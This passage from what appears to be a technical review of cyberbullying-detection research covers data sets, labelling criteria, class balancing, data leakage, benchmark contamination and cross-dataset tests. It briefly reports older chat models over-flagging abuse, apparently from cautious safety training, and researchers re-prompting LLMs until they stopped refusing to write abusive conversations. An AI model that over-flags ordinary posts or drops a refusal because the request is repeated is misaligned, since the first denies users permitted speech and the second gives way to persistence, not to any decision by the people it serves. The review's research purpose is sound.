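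| Ziems and colleagues, 2020 | Tweet, shown with its thread | 5,537 | 75% aggressive, 16% with harmful intent | Most of three crowd workers said yes to that criterion |

Different data sets can share a name. Ogunleye and Dharmaraj's version of FormSpring was about 6% bullying. Ziems and colleagues list two other studies that used FormSpring posts, one with 3,915 posts and 14.2% bullying, the other with 13,160 posts and 19.4%. A program that flags every post would have an F1 of 0.11 on the 6% version and 0.32 on the 19.4% version. Yi and Zubiaga warn that published sets do not always match the papers that describe them. They list a 2018 ASKfm set, apparently the one made by Van Hee and colleagues, with 90,296 posts and 15% positive.

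Researchers who study cyberbullying also use the Wikipedia set, but its annotators looked for personal attacks, which can be a single rude comment between two editors who never meet again. A good score on it is evidence about detecting abusive language, and calling that cyberbullying detection makes a different claim.

### The balanced tweet set

Many papers use the balanced tweet set, which has five classes of bullying and one of harmless tweets. Wang, Fu and Lu (2020) created it in *SOSNet* because earlier sets contained far more of some kinds of bullying than others, which makes it hard to train a classifier to recognise what a bully attacks. Wang's *Fine-Grained Balanced Cyberbullying Dataset* provides it as six files of 8,000 tweets, one for each class. Yi and Zubiaga give the share of bullying tweets as 16%, which is about the share of a single class, but the five bullying classes together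 make up 83%.

Wang and colleagues started with tweets from six earlier sets, some of them about hate speech, and sorted the tweets labelled positive into the five bullying classes by hand. Few tweets fell under age or ethnicity, so they searched Twitter for more. For each class they picked starting words, such as "middle school" for age, and ranked the most distinctive words in the tweets that matched. They combined the top three into a new search, which could add as many as 5,000 tweets, and repeated the process until the list of words stabilized. They describe their quality control on the new tweets as "a brief visual check".

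| Class | Sorted by hand | After the searches | Share added by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 165 | 10,010 | 98% |
| Ethnicity | 272 | 12,730 | 98% |
| Gender | 6,489 | 10,277 | 37% |
| Religion | 1,933 | 9,367 | 79% |
| Other | 7,717 | 8,084 | 5% |

The researchers then drew 8,000 tweets at random from each class. Nearly all the tweets in the age and ethnicity files are therefore labelled "bullying" only because they matched a search.

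In the paper's illustration, one tweet labelled as age is a sarcastic greeting to "all the girls who bullied me in middle and high school", and one labelled as ethnicity asks people to stop demonising black women's sexuality. The experiment left out the harmless class, so both counted as bullying, although the first comes from a victim and the second objects to abuse. The source data may explain the first label. Of the 165 age tweets sorted by hand, 94 came from the set whose makers had searched for "bully" and collected many reports of bullying.

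Keyword searches also make the classes easier to tell apart, because a classifier can easily recognise tweets that researchers found by searching for a class's typical words. The best result on the 40,000 bullying tweets came from a method that counts words, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their searches had reduced the variety of vocabulary. In a smaller test on 1,000 tweets, their own classifier made 73 mistakes, only 14 of them on tweets added by search. If the test tweets followed the shares in the table, about 630 came from searches, and the error rate would be about 2% for those and 16% for the tweets sorted by hand. The gap in error rates may be partly because the classifier most often confused the "gender" and "other" classes, which contain the fewest added tweets. Wang and colleagues took the low number of mistakes on added tweets as a sign that the search method was robust,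 but it could also mean that those tweets were easier to classify.

Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the classifier's supposed mistakes were better answers than the labels. For example, a tweet that valued one man's testimony as highly as two women's was labelled "religion", but the classifier chose "gender". The set also inherits weaknesses from its sources. About half of the bullying tweets that the researchers started with (8,900 of 17,583) came from a hate speech set in which, according to Madukwe and colleagues, nine users had written all the tweets labelled racist. The copy of the balanced set used in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* has 308 fewer tweets than the original, so users should check their copy for changes and repeated tweets before training on it.

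### Labelling each criterion separately

Ziems and colleagues split the definition of bullying into parts and asked about each one. Their annotators saw the full reply thread of a tweet and up to 15 recent messages from its author to other people in the thread. They judged five criteria:

- **Aggressive language.** The tweet contains at least one phrase that is insulting, threatening, hostile or similar, whatever the author meant.
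- **Repetition.** The target has received at least two aggressive messages, from the author or from others in the thread.
- **Harmful intent.** The author wanted to distress the target or damage their image, and the target did not respond as if to a joke.
- **Visibility among peers.** Someone other than the target has liked, shared or answered one of the author's messages.
- **Power imbalance.** There is strong evidence that the author or the target has more power, for example through fame, social position or the support of others.

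The researchers recruited 170 crowd workers, who had to answer at least six of seven quiz questions correctly. Workers spent a median of 61 seconds on a thread. Three workers judged each tweet, and the majority answer became the label. After the researchers removed tweets with missing threads or targets that nobody could identify, 5,537 tweets remained.

They also asked the workers whether, by their own intuition, each tweet was cyberbullying. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share that were. The figure is 0.7% of all tweets in its table, but 10.5% of aggressive tweets in its text. Since 74.8% of the tweets were aggressive, the second figure implies at least 7.9% of all tweets. The same calculation for harmful intent matches the table, since 21.5% of aggressive tweets is 16.1% of all tweets. The researchers also had workers label 222 random tweets that mentioned another user, and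 six of them (2.7%) were cyberbullying. Filtering for aggression should raise that share, so the 0.7% may be a mistake. The random sample is too small to settle the question, because its result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Agreement on the cyberbullying question was also poor, with a kappa of 0.18.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each criterion. The text-only version used word sequences, dictionary counts, readability and sentiment. Another version added follower counts, the overlap between the two users' networks, their past messages to each other and the rest of the thread. The last column below gives the F1 of a program that flags every tweet, calculated from the share of tweets labelled as meeting the criterion.

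| Criterion | Share positive | Kappa | F1, text only | F1, text and context | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | 74.8% | 0.23 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.856 |
| Repetition | 6.6% | 0.18 | 0.094 | 0.287 | 0.124 |
| Harmful intent | 16.1% | 0.42 | 0.467 | 0.538 | 0.277 |
| Visibility among peers | 30.1% | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.455 | 0.463 |
| Author has more power | 3.1% | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.140 | 0.060 |
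| Target has more power | 34.3% | 0.37 | 0.470 | 0.739 | 0.511 |

Ziems and colleagues conclude that text-based methods detect aggression well but fail to detect the social side of bullying reliably. The failure is clear, since the text-only classifier found just 7.3% of the tweets labelled as repetition, and harmful intent is the only criterion on which its F1 beats flagging every tweet. The aggression result is less impressive than it looks. Three quarters of the tweets had that label after filtering, so flagging every tweet would give 75% precision, compared with the classifier's 82%.

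The classifiers failed partly because they lacked information. The words of a tweet don't show how many followers the target has, and adding such facts raised the F1 for the target's power from 0.47 to 0.74. Unreliable labels also contributed. Annotators barely agreed on repetition or on the author's power, so no classifier could match those labels consistently. The classifiers were simple, and a current LLM would understand the wording of a tweet far better, but if it received only the tweet, it would still lack those facts about the thread and the people in it.

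The context measures also partly reflected friendship, since aggressive tweets were less often harmful when the author and the target usually wrote about similar things. Harmful tweets typically came from people who had written to the target many times and received few replies.

### Labelling whole sessions

Some sets label a session, meaning a post and the comments under it. One research team made the Instagram and Vine sets this way. The team used only sessions with at least 15 comments so that annotators could judge repetition. It gave five crowd workers a definition that separated bullying from aggression, required them to pass test questions, and excluded anyone who finished too quickly. Of the ten sets that Yi and Zubiaga reviewed, only these two and the MySpace set both label sessions and follow a definition that includes repetition and power. All three date from 2015 or earlier.

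Labels change when annotators read the whole session. Ziems and colleagues cite a study of the Instagram data in which only 30% of the sessions containing profanity were bullying. The most negative posts tended to be about politics, sport or private matters between friends.

A session label doesn't show a moderator which comment to remove, and a score per session can't be compared with a score per post. Even a session can be too short to capture the whole pattern. If four classmates each write one comment under every photo a girl posts for three weeks, each session contains only four of their comments, and an annotator who sees one photo at a time misses most of the repetition.

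Later Instagram data sets have more detailed labels within each session. *Data Resources*, a page from a research group at Loyola University Chicago, offers one from 2020 that labels both sessions and individual comments. Hamlett, Powell and colleagues created another because most available sets only recorded whether something was cyberbullying. Its data record, *BullyBlocker Instagram Coding Dataset* (2022), lists labels for the type of content, its purpose and its direction. Purpose comes close to intent, and direction can help to separate a one-sided attack from a quarrel. *A benchmark framework for detecting cyberbullying* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) combines work on definitions with a new data set and an evaluation of detection methods.

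### Conversations written by language models

Real conversations between teenagers are hard to obtain and share, for legal and ethical reasons, and reading them can distress annotators. Some researchers therefore have LLMs write bullying conversations. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared 120 such conversations with ten that they call authentic. Teenagers produced those ten by role-play, taking the parts of bully, victim and supporters in four scenarios, such as a shy boy inviting his classmates to his ballet performance.

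The researchers gave the same scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2, and each model wrote 40 conversations. When a model refused to write abuse, they repeated the request until it complied. GPT-4o then labelled every message as harmful or harmless, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones.

The models reproduced the broad structure of the teenagers' role-plays. Each role wrote roughly the right share of the messages, and bullies gave more orders and made more accusations than victims. The models did much worse on the details. Grok's bullies swore more than four times as often as the teenagers playing bullies and joked much less, in 3% of their messages instead of 13%. GPT-4o's bullies swore far less than the teenagers. Three human raters saw bullying in all the excerpts from the role-plays, Grok and Llama, but in only two thirds of those from GPT-4o. In the role-plays,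 a quarter of the messages from the victim's supporters were defensive or apologetic, compared with 99% in Grok's conversations.

The lack of joking matters for training because annotators and classifiers have the most trouble with jokes. A classifier trained on Grok's conversations could learn to associate bullying with heavy swearing and miss bullies who make fun of people. The comparison is limited because it uses ten role-plays and models from early 2025, and because GPT itself counted the jokes and defensive messages. Kazemi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on synthetic conversations did almost as well as those trained on authentic ones.

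Synthetic conversations are less suitable for testing. The researchers requested bullying in every conversation, so the set has no ordinary chats between friends on which to measure false positives. If an LLM supplies the labels, a high F1 shows that the classifier's output closely matches the LLM's labels.

### Is it enough to detect single abusive messages?

Researchers who label single messages can argue that finding abuse is useful whether or not it amounts to bullying. Wang and colleagues hope that catching individual malicious tweets will stop the harm before it builds into cyberbullying.

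*Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, by Meta managers Davis and Bhattacharyya, gives the example of "hi slut" posted on a woman's profile. The greeting may be affectionate from a close friend, but it can be harmful from someone she hardly knows or from several people at once. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell these cases apart. Van Hee and colleagues' annotators tagged a similar greeting, "hi bitches, in for a movie?", as an insult but did not count it as bullying.

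Davis and Bhattacharyya explain that derogatory sexual terms of this kind break Meta's rules regardless of intent. When a rule bans certain words, the message contains all the evidence a moderator needs, and a single-message classifier can enforce the rule. But the rule also prevents close friends from greeting each other with those words. The argument for judging messages individually is convincing for explicit threats too, since they call for action even if the sender has never written to the victim before.

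Abusive language can help narrow down a large stream of posts, but it does little to separate bullying from other aggressive posts. In Van Hee and colleagues' test set, a list of profanities caught 79% of the English posts related to bullying, but it also flagged 37% of the harmless ones. For Dutch, it caught only about half of the posts related to bullying. Ziems and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between aggressive language and bullying in their random sample, though that sample included only 14 aggressive tweets. Among tweets already filtered for aggression, the correlation was 0.22, while harmful intent still had a correlation of 0.68 with bullying.

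An operator can therefore use an abuse classifier well if a reviewer, or a second system with access to the thread and the users' history, judges the posts that the classifier flags. That second step can't catch bullying that the classifier missed because the posts contained no abusive words.

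## Training a classifier and splitting the data correctly

A benchmark score depends on the labels, the type of classifier, how the researchers compensate for the shortage of bullying examples, and how they split the posts into training and test sets. A careless split lets information from the test posts reach the classifier during training. This leakage can raise a mediocre classifier's F1 above 0.90.

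### One message through three kinds of system

The main types of classifier differ in how they handle "Nobody wants you here" and "nobody here wants you to leave", which share four words but have opposite meanings.

A linear model that counts only single words gives the friendly and hostile messages the same total, apart from the weights of "to" and "leave". Adding two-word phrases helps, because only the hostile message contains "nobody wants". Many researchers also use TF-IDF, which makes a word count for more if few posts contain it. The linear models in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* used 5,000 such words and phrases. Scoring a post takes only a few additions, so the model can run on every post with very little computation, and an operator can look up which words led to a flag. The model fails on wording absent from the training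 posts, because a new insult has no weight.

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, neural networks that turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and then revise each list in light of the others, layer after layer. As a result, "wants" gets different numbers in the two messages. A developer first trains the network on a huge amount of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune it by adjusting all its internal numbers, or parameters, on labelled posts. The network can learn to separate the two messages if the training posts include enough similar cases.

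RoBERTa has 125 million parameters (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*). It usually runs on a graphics processor but needs little enough computation to screen large numbers of posts. Kath and colleagues report that classifiers of this type may catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm, cultural context or coded language, and that training them requires thousands of hand-labelled examples. The system in *A Fusion of context-aware based BanglaBERT and Two-Layer Stacked LSTM Framework* (Raquib, Polok and colleagues, 2026) cuts every comment off after 64 word pieces, so a threat at the end of a long comment would not affect its score.

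To use an LLM, an operator writes a prompt with the rules, the message and a list of permitted answers. This involves no training on labelled posts. The operator can change a rule by editing a sentence, and can add the thread or the sender's earlier messages to the prompt. However, using an LLM takes much more computation. With 1,000 words of rules, the LLM processes about 250 times as much text as the four-word message contains, although some systems can store the processed rules and reuse them. Even gpt-oss-20b, a small LLM from OpenAI, has 20 billion parameters, 160 times as many as RoBERTa.

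LLMs can also give answers that match none of the classes, which the other systems can't. *A Machine Learning Approach* asked the larger GPT-OSS 120B to sort posts into ten classes, and 31.6% of its answers matched none of them. The researchers excluded those answers when they calculated the model's score. If they had counted them as errors, its accuracy would have been at most 68.4%.

An LLM may also tend to flag too much or too little. Kath and colleagues describe tests in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML flagged too little abuse, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 flagged too much, apparently because their safety training had made them cautious. Those models are several years old, so an operator has to test a current LLM to find out whether it flags too much or too little.

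### Class weights and oversampling

If only 5% of the training posts are bullying, a classifier can achieve a low total error by concentrating on the other 95%. Philipo and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such data tend to label most posts as harmless. Researchers have several ways to counter this:

- **Class weights** multiply the error on each bullying post, here by 19, so that both classes contribute equally to the total.
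- **Oversampling** adds copies of the bullying posts until the classes are equal.
- **Undersampling** discards harmless posts instead.
- **SMOTE** creates artificial examples. It takes the numbers that represent one bullying post, finds a similar bullying post, and adds a new point between the two.
- **Text augmentation** creates altered copies, for example by replacing words with synonyms.

None of these methods adds real examples of bullying. Giving bullying posts a weight of 19 multiplies the classifier's estimated odds of bullying by about 19, so a post with a true 5% chance of being bullying receives a score of about 0.5. This is similar to lowering the threshold, which raises recall and reduces precision, but the operator can no longer read the scores as probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of SMOTE, therefore raises the question of whether oversampling adds anything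 to a strong classifier with a well-chosen threshold.

Recent results suggest that resampling the training data to balance the classes often adds little. Raquib and colleagues trained a transformer on Bangla comments from Facebook and TikTok, with five labels that a comment can carry in any combination. Its F1 was 0.880 on the original training data and 0.884 with oversampling. When they repeated the experiment on five splits of the data, F1 varied by 0.012, three times as much as the gain. Undersampling raised recall from 0.88 to 0.92 but lowered precision from 0.88 to 0.75.

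Oversampling is also awkward when posts have several labels. Copying a comment labelled both spam and bullying adds to both classes, so Raquib and colleagues' oversampling tripled the number of bullying comments, even though bullying was already the most common label.

Nge and colleagues combined SMOTE with class weights for six classifiers on four hate speech data sets. Macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, rose in 11 of 24 cases, fell in 11 and stayed the same in two. The worst results were on a set of mostly implicit hate speech, where RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.40. SMOTE suits text poorly because a point halfway between two posts may not correspond to any sentence a person would write. *An optimized Arabic cyberbullying detection approach based on genetic algorithms* acknowledges this problem with its own use of SMOTE on word counts.

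Balancing helped more in *A Machine Learning Approach*. It raised the macro-F1 of MentalBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on mental health forums, from 0.73 to 0.76, and most of the gain came from rare mental health classes. The linear model's macro-F1 was 0.67 with or without oversampling.

### Benchmark results from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Van Hee and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.64 on English ASKfm posts with a linear model. The earlier F1 scores they listed, all on other data, ranged from 0.47 to 0.78 on unbalanced sets and were 0.77 on two balanced ones. A Twitter study that used SMOTE had reported 0.94, but that was a micro average, which can be high even if a classifier finds little bullying.

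The table lists their result alongside those from 2025 and 2026. The last column, calculated from the class balance, gives the score of a program that assigns every post the same label.

| Data set and study | Positive share | Metric | Linear model | Fine-tuned transformer | LLM | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASKfm, English, bullying (Van Hee and colleagues) | 4.7% | F1, bullying | 0.64 | – | – | 0.09 |
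| Tweets and mental health posts (*A Machine Learning Approach*) | 11.5% in four bullying classes | Macro-F1, ten classes | 0.67 | 0.76 | Below 0.76, prompted | 0.06 |
| Bangla comments, bullying and other abuse (Raquib and colleagues) | 54% bullying, 7–13% for other labels | F1, five labels combined | 0.73 | 0.88 | – | About 0.3 |
| Stormfront forum, hate speech (Nge and colleagues) | 10.9% | Macro-F1 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.82, trained on labels | 0.47 |
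| Gab and Reddit, hate speech (Nge and colleagues) | 36% | Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91, trained on labels | 0.39 |
| Extremist groups' tweets, implicit hate speech (Nge and colleagues) | 24% | Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48, trained on labels | 0.43 |

The advantage of transformers over word counts depends heavily on the data. It is very large on the Stormfront set, but on the four bullying classes in *A Machine Learning Approach*, ordinary fine-tuned BERT had a mean F1 of 0.84, the same as the linear model, and MentalBERT reached 0.89. Those tweets come from the balanced tweet set, whose makers found most of the age and ethnicity tweets by keyword search. A word-count model needs little more than the most distinctive words in the age class, "school", "high" and "bullied", to identify that class.

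The same experiment had no class for harmless tweets. The ordinary posts came from a Reddit forum for teenagers, so the bullying classes may have been easy to recognise by their Twitter style alone. The researchers argue against this by pointing out that MentalBERT mistook only 1.5% of bullying tweets for mental health posts, but a classifier that had learned to tell the two websites apart would also make few such mistakes.

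The scores provide no evidence that any of the six classifiers can detect implicit hate speech. The best accuracy was 75.7%, slightly below the 76% that a program would reach by flagging nothing. The word-count model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.31, well below the 0.5 of a random ranking, which may indicate a problem with the data or the test.

#### Where prompted LLMs do better

A prompted LLM is most useful when there are few labelled examples to train on. Kath and colleagues give the example of new slang, which spreads faster than people can label it. An LLM can also use information about the people involved. In an experiment they describe, GPT-3.5 received a psychological profile of the user along with each message, and its weighted F1 for harmful messages rose by between 1.5% and 4.4%. The profiles also made its answers less stable, since up to 9% of them flipped when the profile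 and the message conflicted.

With many labelled examples, a small trained classifier can match or beat a prompted LLM. MentalBERT outperformed GPT-OSS 120B on the ten-class task, although the LLM was given no examples of the data set's labels, and stronger LLMs have since appeared. In another experiment that Kath and colleagues describe, researchers had three LLMs label 48,330 texts for media bias, then trained small classifiers on the majority labels. The classifiers beat the LLMs by 5% to 9% on the MCC, a measure of the correlation between labels and predictions. Although detecting media bias is a different task, an operator could use the same method to train a bullying classifier that has some of an LLM's labelling ability and is much cheaper to run.

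Training the LLM on labelled posts makes its comparison with smaller transformers fairer. When Nge and colleagues did this, gpt-oss-20b had a higher macro-F1 than RoBERTa on all three sets in the table, but by no more than 0.01. That is a small gain from a model with 160 times as many parameters, for a platform that already has thousands of posts labelled under its own rules.

### Two near-perfect scores and their correction

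In 2017 and 2018, two research teams reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on a public set of tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) set out to test how well the two systems worked on other data. They recovered 14,949 of the tweets, 32% of them hateful, and nearly reproduced the published scores using the teams' own code. They also found from the code that test tweets had influenced the training in both experiments.

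Badjatiya and colleagues' 2017 system worked in two stages. A neural network first learned a list of numbers for each word from the labelled tweets. A set of decision trees then predicted each tweet's label from the average of its words' numbers. The team held back test tweets when training the second stage but trained the first on the entire data set, including the test labels, so the word numbers already contained information about those labels. When Arango and colleagues built the numbers from the training tweets alone, macro-F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.73, and F1 for sexist tweets from 0.89 to 0.61.

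Agrawal and Awekar, who presented their 2018 system as cyberbullying detection, made a different mistake. They tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and copied only the hateful tweets in the training set, macro-F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.80. F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.75 for racist tweets, but only from 0.93 to 0.88 for tweets that were neither racist nor sexist.

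#### How copies get into the test set

If a team includes each bullying post five times and then assigns 20% of all posts to the test set at random, about 99.8% of the bullying posts in the test set will also have a copy in the training set. A test post has no copy in training only if its other four copies also landed in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. With three copies of each post the figure is 96%, and with two it is 80%.

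Arango and colleagues understate the problem in a similar calculation, which assumes three copies of each tweet and a test set of 15%. They find a 38% chance that a given tweet appears in both the training and test sets, and conclude that a program that only looks for duplicates would find 38% of the hateful test tweets. But many tweets have no copy in the test set, and those don't affect the score. Of the hateful copies in the test set, 97.8% have a duplicate in the training set, so the program would have an F1 of about 0.99 without any ability to recognise hate speech in a new tweet.

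The effect on a real classifier can be just as large. Take one that finds 60% of the bullying in new posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 5% of posts are bullying, its F1 is 0.61. Now suppose that the team had used five copies of each bullying post before the split, and that the classifier recognises every post it trained on:

| | Honest split | Five copies before the split |
|---|---|---|
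| Bullying share of the test set | 5% | 21% |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The extra copies raise F1 in two ways. They increase the share of bullying in the test set, which alone would raise F1 to 0.72, and the memorised posts account for the rest of the increase.

SMOTE can cause leakage without copying a test post exactly. If a team applies it before the split, some artificial training examples lie between a training post and a test post, and so carry information about the test post. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) varied the share of test examples used in SMOTE and found that measured accuracy rose with that share.

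#### A few authors behind most of the hateful tweets

Arango and colleagues also found that two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets, with one responsible for 44% of the sexist tweets and the other for 96% of the racist ones. A program that recognised only those two authors and called every other tweet harmless would have a macro-F1 of 0.87. A random split puts tweets by both authors in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by learning their favourite topics and turns of phrase.

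To remove this shortcut, the researchers split the data so that no author appeared in both parts. They also merged the racist and sexist classes.

| Macro-F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues' system | Agrawal and Awekar's system |
|---|---|---|
| Published method, three classes | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Test tweets kept out of training, three classes | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| No author in both parts, two classes | 0.44 | 0.35 |
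| More varied authors, none in both parts, two classes | 0.78 | 0.76 |

When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, Agrawal and Awekar's system found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Its macro-F1 was 0.35, barely above the 0.32 of a program that flags nothing. The drop doesn't prove that the whole earlier score came from recognising authors, because so few people had written the hateful tweets that the training set contained very few examples of how anyone else writes them. A classifier that learned only from language would also have struggled.

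For the last row of the table, the researchers allowed at most 250 tweets per author in each class and added hateful tweets from another data set. Macro-F1 recovered to 0.78 and 0.76, even though the resulting set was only about half the size of the original. Those scores may again be somewhat too high. About half of the hateful tweets, but none of the harmless ones, now came from the second data set, so a classifier could score higher by telling the two data sets apart. However, the new training data also improved results on a third set of tweets.

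The exact drops apply to hate speech in one unusual data set, but the calculation about copied examples applies to any rare class. Author skew may be an even greater problem for bullying, because a bully by definition targets the same victim repeatedly. If a classmate's comments about one girl appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier could predict the label from her name alone.

### Do recent papers still make these mistakes?

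Leakage is common in other fields. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a review that found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey, cites another review that found more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split before oversampling. The survey also checked 71 papers that propose new oversampling methods. In 34 of them, the researchers stated that they had resampled only the training data, and in 36 they did not specify. In the remaining paper, they appeared to have oversampled all the data before splitting it.

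Some researchers publish inflated scores alongside other results. *Linguistic Markers of Pain Communication on X (Formerly Twitter) in US States* reports 94.7% accuracy with SMOTE applied to all the data, but labels it as such and also gives results with SMOTE applied only to the training data.

There is no comparable count for cyberbullying papers, but several recent ones avoid the oversampling mistake. Raquib and colleagues resampled only the training part, as did the Arabic study. *A Machine Learning Approach* also removed duplicates from the merged data before splitting it, then balanced only the training part and kept the natural imbalance in the test set.

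The results of Nge and colleagues contain a possible exception. After text augmentation, the macro-F1 of their word-count model on Stormfront rose from 0.56 to 0.98, while all five neural networks got slightly worse. They write that they augmented only training data, but they trained the word-count model by cross-validation within that data, holding back a different tenth for testing each time. If they created the altered copies before dividing the data into tenths, versions of the same sentence would have appeared in both the training and test portions.

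The published figures fit this explanation. After augmentation, the word-count model's accuracy and macro-F1 are identical to three decimal places on all four data sets, which is typical of a balanced test set. If the test set had kept Stormfront's real share of hate speech, an accuracy of 0.982 would have allowed a macro-F1 of at most about 0.957. This is an inference, which other researchers can check using the team's public code.

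Splitting one author's posts between the training and test sets and failing to remove duplicates both seem to be more common than oversampling before the split. *Culturally aware comparative evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* describes a random 80/20 split that preserves the shares of six bullying and non-bullying classes but can put one author's posts in both sets. Jelodar, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Healthcare and Mental Health Through Early Cyberbullying Detection?*, list three steps for cleaning their tweets, which don't include removing duplicates. Two of the steps, cutting words down to their stems and deleting common words, can make different tweets identical.

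A high score can also depend on one favorable split of the data. Raquib and colleagues' headline F1 of 0.884 comes from a single split, but their five further splits gave scores between 0.832 and 0.845. The gap may exist because the first test set was easier or because the scores for the five labels were averaged differently.

### Test sets in the training data of LLMs

Much of the text used to train an LLM comes from the internet and may include public benchmarks, which researchers call contamination. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes degrees of contamination, from text about a benchmark to the test examples together with their labels. Contamination is most serious when it includes the labels, because the LLM can reproduce an answer instead of working it out.

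Contamination is a plausible risk for bullying data. Anyone can download the balanced tweet set with its text and labels together. The hate speech set that Arango and colleagues studied is safer because its makers published only tweet IDs and labels. An LLM could have trained on those tweets, but its training data would not have paired them with their labels unless someone had reposted the full set.

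Contamination is hard to detect. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual check, which is to search the training data for passages from the test set. The developers of GPT-3 looked for matching runs of 13 words. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial LLMs because they have no access to the training data. The 13-word check also misses posts shorter than 13 words, such as "nobody wants you here".

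*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) offers a statistical test for contamination that doesn't require access to the training data. The examples in most data sets could appear in any order. If an LLM assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions, it has almost certainly trained on the data set in that order. The test can't detect an LLM that trained on the posts separately or in another order, so a negative result doesn't rule out contamination.

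For someone choosing a system, the practical solution is to test LLMs on posts written after the LLM's training period ended and never published with labels. The operator should also avoid pasting a private test set into a chatbot whose provider may train on conversations. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists contamination after release among the risks.

### A procedure for a sound split

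1. **Remove duplicates first.** Clean the text, then look for identical posts, because cleaning can make different posts the same. Look for near-copies as well, such as reposts with one word added. If two copies have different labels, have someone check them.

2. **Split by author and date.** Put all of an author's posts in the same part, and keep each thread whole so that a victim's conversation doesn't end up on both sides. Use the latest posts for testing, since a deployed classifier always works on posts newer than its training data. If an author was active in both periods, leave out that author's posts from one of them. Many public data sets don't identify authors. The organisers of one hate speech competition refused Arango and colleagues' request for this information, partly on privacy grounds. Publishers of new sets could replace each name with a random code, which would still show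 which posts belong together.

3. **Resample only the training part.** The same rule applies to everything else that the researchers calculate from the data, including the vocabulary, word frequencies and word numbers. In cross-validation, they have to repeat these steps within each round, using only that round's training posts.

4. **Tune on a separate part.** Hold back a validation set for choosing the model, the settings, the threshold and the wording of an LLM's prompt. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) warns that repeated use of a test set turns it into part of the development process. If a team compares twenty equally good classifiers on the same test set, and each score has an independent random error of about 0.02, the best score will be about 0.04 too high on average.

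5. **Report each class with an interval.** In *A Machine Learning Approach*, MentalBERT's recall for gender-based bullying was 0.93 on 167 tweets, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.88 to 0.96. BERT's recall of 0.95 falls within that range, and the difference between them is about three tweets. If a few authors wrote many of the test posts, the true uncertainty is larger. Researchers can estimate it by repeatedly drawing authors at random, with all their posts, and recalculating the score each time.

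## Testing on other data sets, hard cases and different groups of users

Even when the data are split properly, the test posts come from the same platform as the training posts, and the same people usually labelled both under the same guide. The test score can't show how the classifier would do on another platform, whether it fails on a particular kind of sentence, or whether its mistakes mostly affect one group of people. Researchers study these questions by testing classifiers on other data sets, writing short test cases, and calculating error rates separately for each group. Most of this work concerns hate speech or abusive language, though some of the tests across data sets use posts labelled as bullying.

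### Training on one data set and testing on another

Larochelle and Khoury (2020), in *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, trained the same type of neural network on each of eight data sets, then tested each classifier on all eight test sets. They merged all harmful labels into one positive class, which they called cyberbullying, but only the Formspring set has bullying labels. The mean recall in the table is calculated from their results.

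| Training data | Positive label | Precision and recall, own test set | Mean recall, other seven sets | Precision and recall, Formspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Hate speech or offensive language | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.31, 0.65 |
| Tweets | Racism or sexism | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Formspring | Bullying | 0.53, 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.53, 0.57 |
| Social network comments | Insults to someone in the conversation | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.19, 0.68 |
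| Stormfront forum | Hate speech | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.41, 0.28 |
| Wikipedia comments | Six kinds of toxic comment | 0.51, 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.21, 0.84 |
| News site comments | Six kinds of toxic comment | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.30, 0.74 |
| Wikipedia comments | Personal attacks | 0.84, 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.26, 0.78 |

Precision or recall fell by as much as 0.8. The classifier trained on offensive tweets found 98% of the positive posts in its own test set but only 14% of those in the news comments.

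The same classifier's precision fell from 0.98 on its own tweets to 0.31 on Formspring. About 83% of those tweets were positive, compared with 6% of the Formspring posts. Applying the prevalence formula to these figures gives a false positive rate of about 10% on the tweets and 9% on Formspring. Precision therefore fell only because recall dropped from 0.98 to 0.65 and because a much smaller share of the Formspring posts were positive, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

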